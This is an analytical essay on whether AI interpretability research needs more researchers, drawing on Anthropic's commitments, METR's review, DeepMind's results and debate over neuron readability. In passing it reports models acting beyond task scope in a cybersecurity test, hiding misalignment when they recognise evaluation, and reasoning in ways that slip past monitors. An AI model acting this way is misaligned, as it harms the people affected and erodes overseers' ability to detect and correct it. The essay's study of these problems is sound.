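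The audit before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested the model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Better interpretability tools might not have helped, because they read the activations a model produces on some input, and no one had supplied an input like this one. The 2027 goal therefore also depends on how good people are at inventing tests for problems that appear only in unusual situations.

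### The commitment Anthropic retired

The 2027 goal stayed vague, but in February 2026 Anthropic made a more modest commitment with a target date of 1 October 2026. It would use interpretability in its alignment assessments, which examine whether a model has harmful or deceptive tendencies, to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company had high confidence in the parts of this commitment that did not involve interpretability and moderate confidence in the parts that did. It warned that applying the tools to a new model might take longer than the time available before release.

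Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It said interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that interpretability evidence appeared in all recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". A separate check of training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed, so the company no longer ran it routinely.

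Anthropic did not say whether the interpretability evidence amounted to a "meaningful signal". It could have made a decent case that it did, since the hidden evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 is the kind of thing behavioural methods can miss. But it labelled this goal only "retired", though it labelled others "completed" the same day, and it admitted falling short on the testing needed to judge how far to trust an assessment.

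After this change, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) had no dated alignment goal. The company kept only a plan to update Claude's published constitution and said it was still considering which goals would be most effective. In the roadmap, Anthropic still expects to have systematic alignment audits in place by the time AI can automate large research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027.

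The next day METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August. Anthropic had argued in that section that a severe, pervasive and undetected problem was very unlikely, partly because its alignment assessment had not found one. It listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

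METR described its review as relatively lightweight. It relied only on the internal version of the report and did not test the tools itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The verdict covers Anthropic's whole case for safety, of which interpretability is one part. Still, it suggests that Anthropic is not close to reliably detecting most problems, because a company that was close should be able to make a much stronger case.

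### New priorities in December

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had substantially changed its priorities over the past year. The team had mainly been trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including catching misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It still does some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training.

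One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, researchers will have to look for it in the activations.

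The recent incidents are another reason. Anthropic had found some itself. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 also took actions beyond the scope of its task in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. Lindsey's team has put effort into investigations such as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability.

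The announcement could be a polite way of scaling back. Anthropic's longest-running interpretability project was to decompose models fully, and that is no longer the main focus. Sparse autoencoders, the project's best-known product, had not helped the automated auditors, while NLAs had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the NLA's verbalizer as fundamentally a black box, which can report what an activation contains without explaining how the model computed it. NLAs are therefore quite different from the circuits that made Amodei feel close to a breakthrough.

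But there is good evidence that the demand is real. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Before it announced the change, the company was also recruiting engineers for audits with deadlines. Demand probably explains the timing of the change, and the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders may help explain which work lost priority.

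The change probably helps the 2027 goal, because the new work is aimed more directly at detecting problems. But any work that takes the team 6 to 18 months will finish between June 2027 and June 2028, which is too late under the strict reading of the deadline and perhaps under the generous one.

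## Does the case show that the field needs more people?

Amodei's appeal and Anthropic's hiring do not by themselves show that interpretability is undersupplied. A field is undersupplied if one more capable researcher would add more there than in the alternatives. The argument for a shortage is that interpretability matters for safety, that it is falling behind AI, and that a leading laboratory is recruiting for it, but none of these premises is about the alternatives.

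### Compared with what?

Amodei compares the progress of interpretability with the progress of AI, which is the right comparison for judging whether good tools will exist in time. Someone choosing a career, however, has to compare interpretability with other safety work, such as monitoring models in use or designing better evaluations. Those fields also have to keep up with AI, so if they are all behind, the fact that interpretability is behind is no reason to choose it over them.

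A field can be much too small for its task and still be the worse choice for one more entrant. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Interpretability | Monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers needed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Researchers now | 300 | 80 |
| Value of success | 100 | 25 |
| Rise in the chance of success from one more researcher | 0.01 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |
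| Expected value of that researcher | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Interpretability has a far larger shortage of researchers than monitoring, and a more valuable goal. But the next researcher would do five times as much good in monitoring, because it is close enough to working that one person noticeably improves its chances of success.

Amodei could reply that he was addressing a community. Suppose 700 people answered his call and raised interpretability's chance of success from 10% to 80%. On average, each would have added 0.1 percentage points, worth 0.1 in the table's units. That is twice the value of the next entrant to monitoring, and monitoring needs only 20 more people. So an appeal to hundreds of people can be right even if the first person to answer it would do better elsewhere.

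This reply works only if each researcher achieves much more when the field is large. Amodei's view that every advance improves the odds is in slight tension with the reply, because it suggests steady gains rather than a field that becomes useful only once it has many researchers.

Personal fit can also change the answer. A neuroscientist who would be ten times as productive as the typical new interpretability researcher, but only average at monitoring, should choose interpretability even given the numbers in the table.

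Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher quoted by VentureBeat, calls interpretability "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. He thinks it matters most in combination with filters, verifiers and human-centred design. The same is true of almost any single safety measure, so his point does not make interpretability a worse choice than the others. But his point does make it harder to argue that interpretability is so important that there is no need to compare it with other measures.

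### What the counts show

A good test would compare the number of full-time researchers in interpretability with the number in each competing field, and estimate what the most recent recruits to each had achieved. The published figures are far too limited for this.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 35 posts from the interpretability team, 50 from the alignment team and 39 from the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to see what they can do. Anthropic was not neglecting interpretability. But a post can be a short note or the result of a year's work by a large group, so these totals are a poor guide to staff numbers.

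Training programmes publish somewhat better figures, but these cover AI safety as a whole. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 alumni of safety fellowships. Over 200 attended MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, and 11 attended IAPS, a policy institute's programme. The dataset groups alumni by programme, not research area, and leaves unanswered how many still work in AI safety one, two or three years later.

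Junior applicants seem to have trouble getting into the field. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Pranjal Garg wrote in December 2026 that he had spent several months applying for short-term research posts in AI safety, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". This is only one case, and not all of his applications were for interpretability projects.

Anthropic, meanwhile, has been looking hard for experienced people. Its interpretability team wanted engineers with years of software experience. In November 2026, Anthropic invited professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers to apply for a residency of six weeks to six months, paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Applicants do not need a background in machine learning, but Anthropic wants them to be able to continue in AI research full-time afterwards, there or elsewhere.

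A field can easily have too many juniors and too few seniors at the same time. A team with two experienced researchers, each able to supervise three newcomers, might get 300 applications for those six places while an engineering post stays empty for half a year. Another applicant would add almost nothing to that team, but a third supervisor would add a great deal and make room for three more juniors.

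A low acceptance rate shows that more people want to do the research than mentors can take on, but the field could still have far too few researchers. Similarly, an unfilled senior post doesn't show that any willing graduate would help. The field may need more engineers with ten years' experience without needing more students who have replicated one paper.

The need for future supervisors is a good reason to keep training students in most sciences, but Amodei's own dates make it a weaker one in interpretability. Someone who began a five-year PhD in autumn 2026 would finish in 2031, in time for the later part of the period in which he expects an "MRI for AI" but long after his "country of geniuses" might arrive.

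### Is the work worth more people?

Doubts about the value of interpretability are older than Amodei's essay. In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which reviewed the ways researchers hoped the field would reduce the risks of AI and found most of them unconvincing. He also thought too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical safety work. He wrote before Anthropic had extracted millions of features from a commercial model or used its tools in an audit, so his essay is now weak evidence about what the tools can do. His complaint about junior researchers remains more relevant because it compares interpretability with other safety work, which the case for urgency does not do.

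Google DeepMind's team provided the most useful evidence against sparse autoencoders, a popular line of work. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress mainly by how well they rebuilt a model's activations from a small number of features. Smith and his colleagues later concluded that they had made "significant tactical errors", because nobody knew how much a lower rebuilding error helped in practice.

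The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but the classifier mostly did not. The autoencoders were also disappointing at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team still considered them powerful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, but it cut back the research because it did not think the method was useful enough "to justify the field's levels of investment".

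That is a judgement of oversupply, at least for one method, from people who had put much of a year into it.

Smith and his colleagues still call on people to join them, but they think an additional interpretability researcher is more likely to have an impact by working on safety problems in modern models and checking progress on a concrete task. They have found that interpretability skills transfer well to "important and neglected problems" outside the field's traditional scope. On this view, the skills are in demand, but some people who have them would do more good by leaving the kind of research they trained for.

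Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had recognised some of its tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern linked to this recognition from the model's activations, its measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to roughly 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this method.

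The example is good evidence that an audit team benefits from people who know how to work with a model's internals. But the winning method was one of the simplest such methods, so the example gives little support for expanding the kind of research that had received most of the effort.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind post, had already challenged Amodei's reasoning in May 2025, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He did not expect any current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, to produce a highly reliable check on superintelligent systems. Interpretability tools make errors and miss things, so finding no deception cannot prove that a model is honest. He still thought interpretability was worth investing in, as one layer of defence among several.

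Nanda's argument weakens the promise of an "MRI for AI" more than the case for recruiting. An unreliable tool can be well worth having if it fails in different cases from the other tools. Whether the next researcher should work on interpretability depends on how much it finds that the other tools miss, and Anthropic's audits have provided only a few examples.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a harsher criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, also from May 2025. They argued that years of work on mechanistic interpretability had produced little of practical use. They suspected the project was hopeless in principle, because an explanation short enough for a person to understand cannot capture such a complex system. They preferred a "top-down" approach, which starts from patterns across a whole network that correspond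 to behaviour of interest, without trying to explain every part.

Complexity is a strong argument against trying to reverse-engineer a model completely, but a much weaker one against building tools that answer one narrow question, such as whether a model thinks it is being tested. Such a tool can be useful without explaining most of the network. Top-down research is also interpretability in the broad sense, since it studies what happens inside a model. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore give newcomers a reason to choose a different branch of the field, but only a limited reason to avoid the field altogether.

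The defenders have conceded part of this by changing their own work. Lindsey argues that safety teams now need interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour and to catch it during training and use. That need is better evidence that the field needs more people than the hope of a complete map, because a team that needs an answer soon can tell whether another researcher helped find it.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

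In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, took a much more hopeful view in a 26,000-word essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He worked with Olah on the early studies of image models and now thinks those studies misread some of their most influential evidence.

One famous neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers took such neurons as evidence of superposition, in which unrelated concepts share neurons. According to MIT Technology Review's account, summarised by Newsroom America in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now believes the neuron was responding to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

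He calls the usual pattern "recursive generalization". A neuron starts with one function and develops related ones from it. In one case, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters in sequence. The final function looks unrelated to the first unless you have watched the neuron develop.

In preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the units examined have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures are not directly comparable because the models, tools and definitions changed in between. Cammarata warns that the new percentages depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on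 what counts as "one thing". He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Others doubt the claim. MIT Technology Review reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda also disputes the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

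Hilton's and Cammarata's figures could both be about right, because recognising what most neurons individually respond to is very different from explaining how they combine to produce a decision.

Some related results do support a return to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons in one part of a language model describe its activity as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder's features do. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons can be described concisely and their activity can be predicted. Cammarata co-wrote that paper, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so the paper is not independent confirmation.

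Shone and Dunlap (2026) are more persuasive because they work at Anthropic, which had done much to popularise the older view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at both what makes each neuron active and what it adds to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

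If Cammarata is right, interpretability is more promising than its critics think, and each researcher can probably achieve more. But the field might not need many more people. Anthropic was short of engineers partly because it had to collect vast numbers of activations and train second networks on them, and researchers who study neurons directly can skip much of that work. Cammarata also wants experiments to run "at agentic scale", with AI agents testing the explanations.

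### Who is making the case?

Anthropic would gain if more people trained in interpretability, because it could fill its own posts more easily and perhaps more cheaply. Amodei also said openly that the company would look for a commercial advantage in the subject. These incentives are a reason to give less weight to the parts of his argument that rest on his word, especially his feeling that the field was close to a breakthrough, though they don't make the argument wrong.

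Amodei seems sincere. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had invested in mechanistic interpretability very early, when the work had little or no commercial value. A company that funds such research for years probably believes in it. But Anthropic could be right that having an interpretability programme is worthwhile even if an extra student would do more good elsewhere.

Amodei's advice to OpenAI and Google DeepMind is harder to explain by self-interest, because stronger teams there would compete with Anthropic for staff and customers. But he gave up nothing by writing it, and he presented it partly as a challenge. Anthropic's release of its circuit-tracing software is better evidence that the company wants the field to grow, since rivals can use the software too.

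The job advertisements show that Anthropic expects another hire to be worth more than the high salary it offers. That is a serious bet, but it concerns value to the company rather than the needs of the field. Anthropic also recruits for other kinds of safety work, and the mentors it names for its residency include the leaders of its alignment training, alignment science and alignment stress-testing teams. If recruitment by a leading laboratory proved that a field needed more people, it would prove the same about those fields, so it would give a newcomer no reason to put interpretability first.

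### If AI agents do the research

AI agents can already do some of the work that the field might have recruited people to do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, published by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues in August 2026, describes agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

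The word "measurable" is important because an agent can try many methods and keep whichever improves the score. Much interpretability research has had no score worth improving, as DeepMind's team found with its autoencoders. The team's advice to choose tasks with clear feedback could also make the research easier to automate. Smith and his colleagues already count agents' ability to carry out some investigations among the field's successes, and Tigges and colleagues used agents to write descriptions of neurons.

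Agents are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, also from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

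Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about whom to recruit. When it announced its residency, it wrote that better models make it more important for researchers to be able to "frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing".

So automation probably lowers the demand for newcomers who would mostly run experiments that someone else designed. It raises the value of people who can choose good problems and notice when an agent's result is wrong, because each of them can now direct far more work. The same change is happening in other safety fields, so it strengthens the case for joining interpretability in particular only if agents without expert help make less progress there than elsewhere. That is plausible for the exploratory part of the field and less plausible for tasks with a clear score.

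Anthropic thinks AI might be able to automate large research teams as soon as early 2027, which also leaves less time for people who change careers to contribute. An experienced engineer who joins an audit team now could be useful before then, but a student starting from scratch probably could not.

Some of the checking will be hard to hand over to AI agents. If the agents have had similar training to the model they inspect, they may share the flaw they are supposed to find and may not report it. A developer will then need people who understand the tools well enough to test the agents' conclusions, though perhaps not many.
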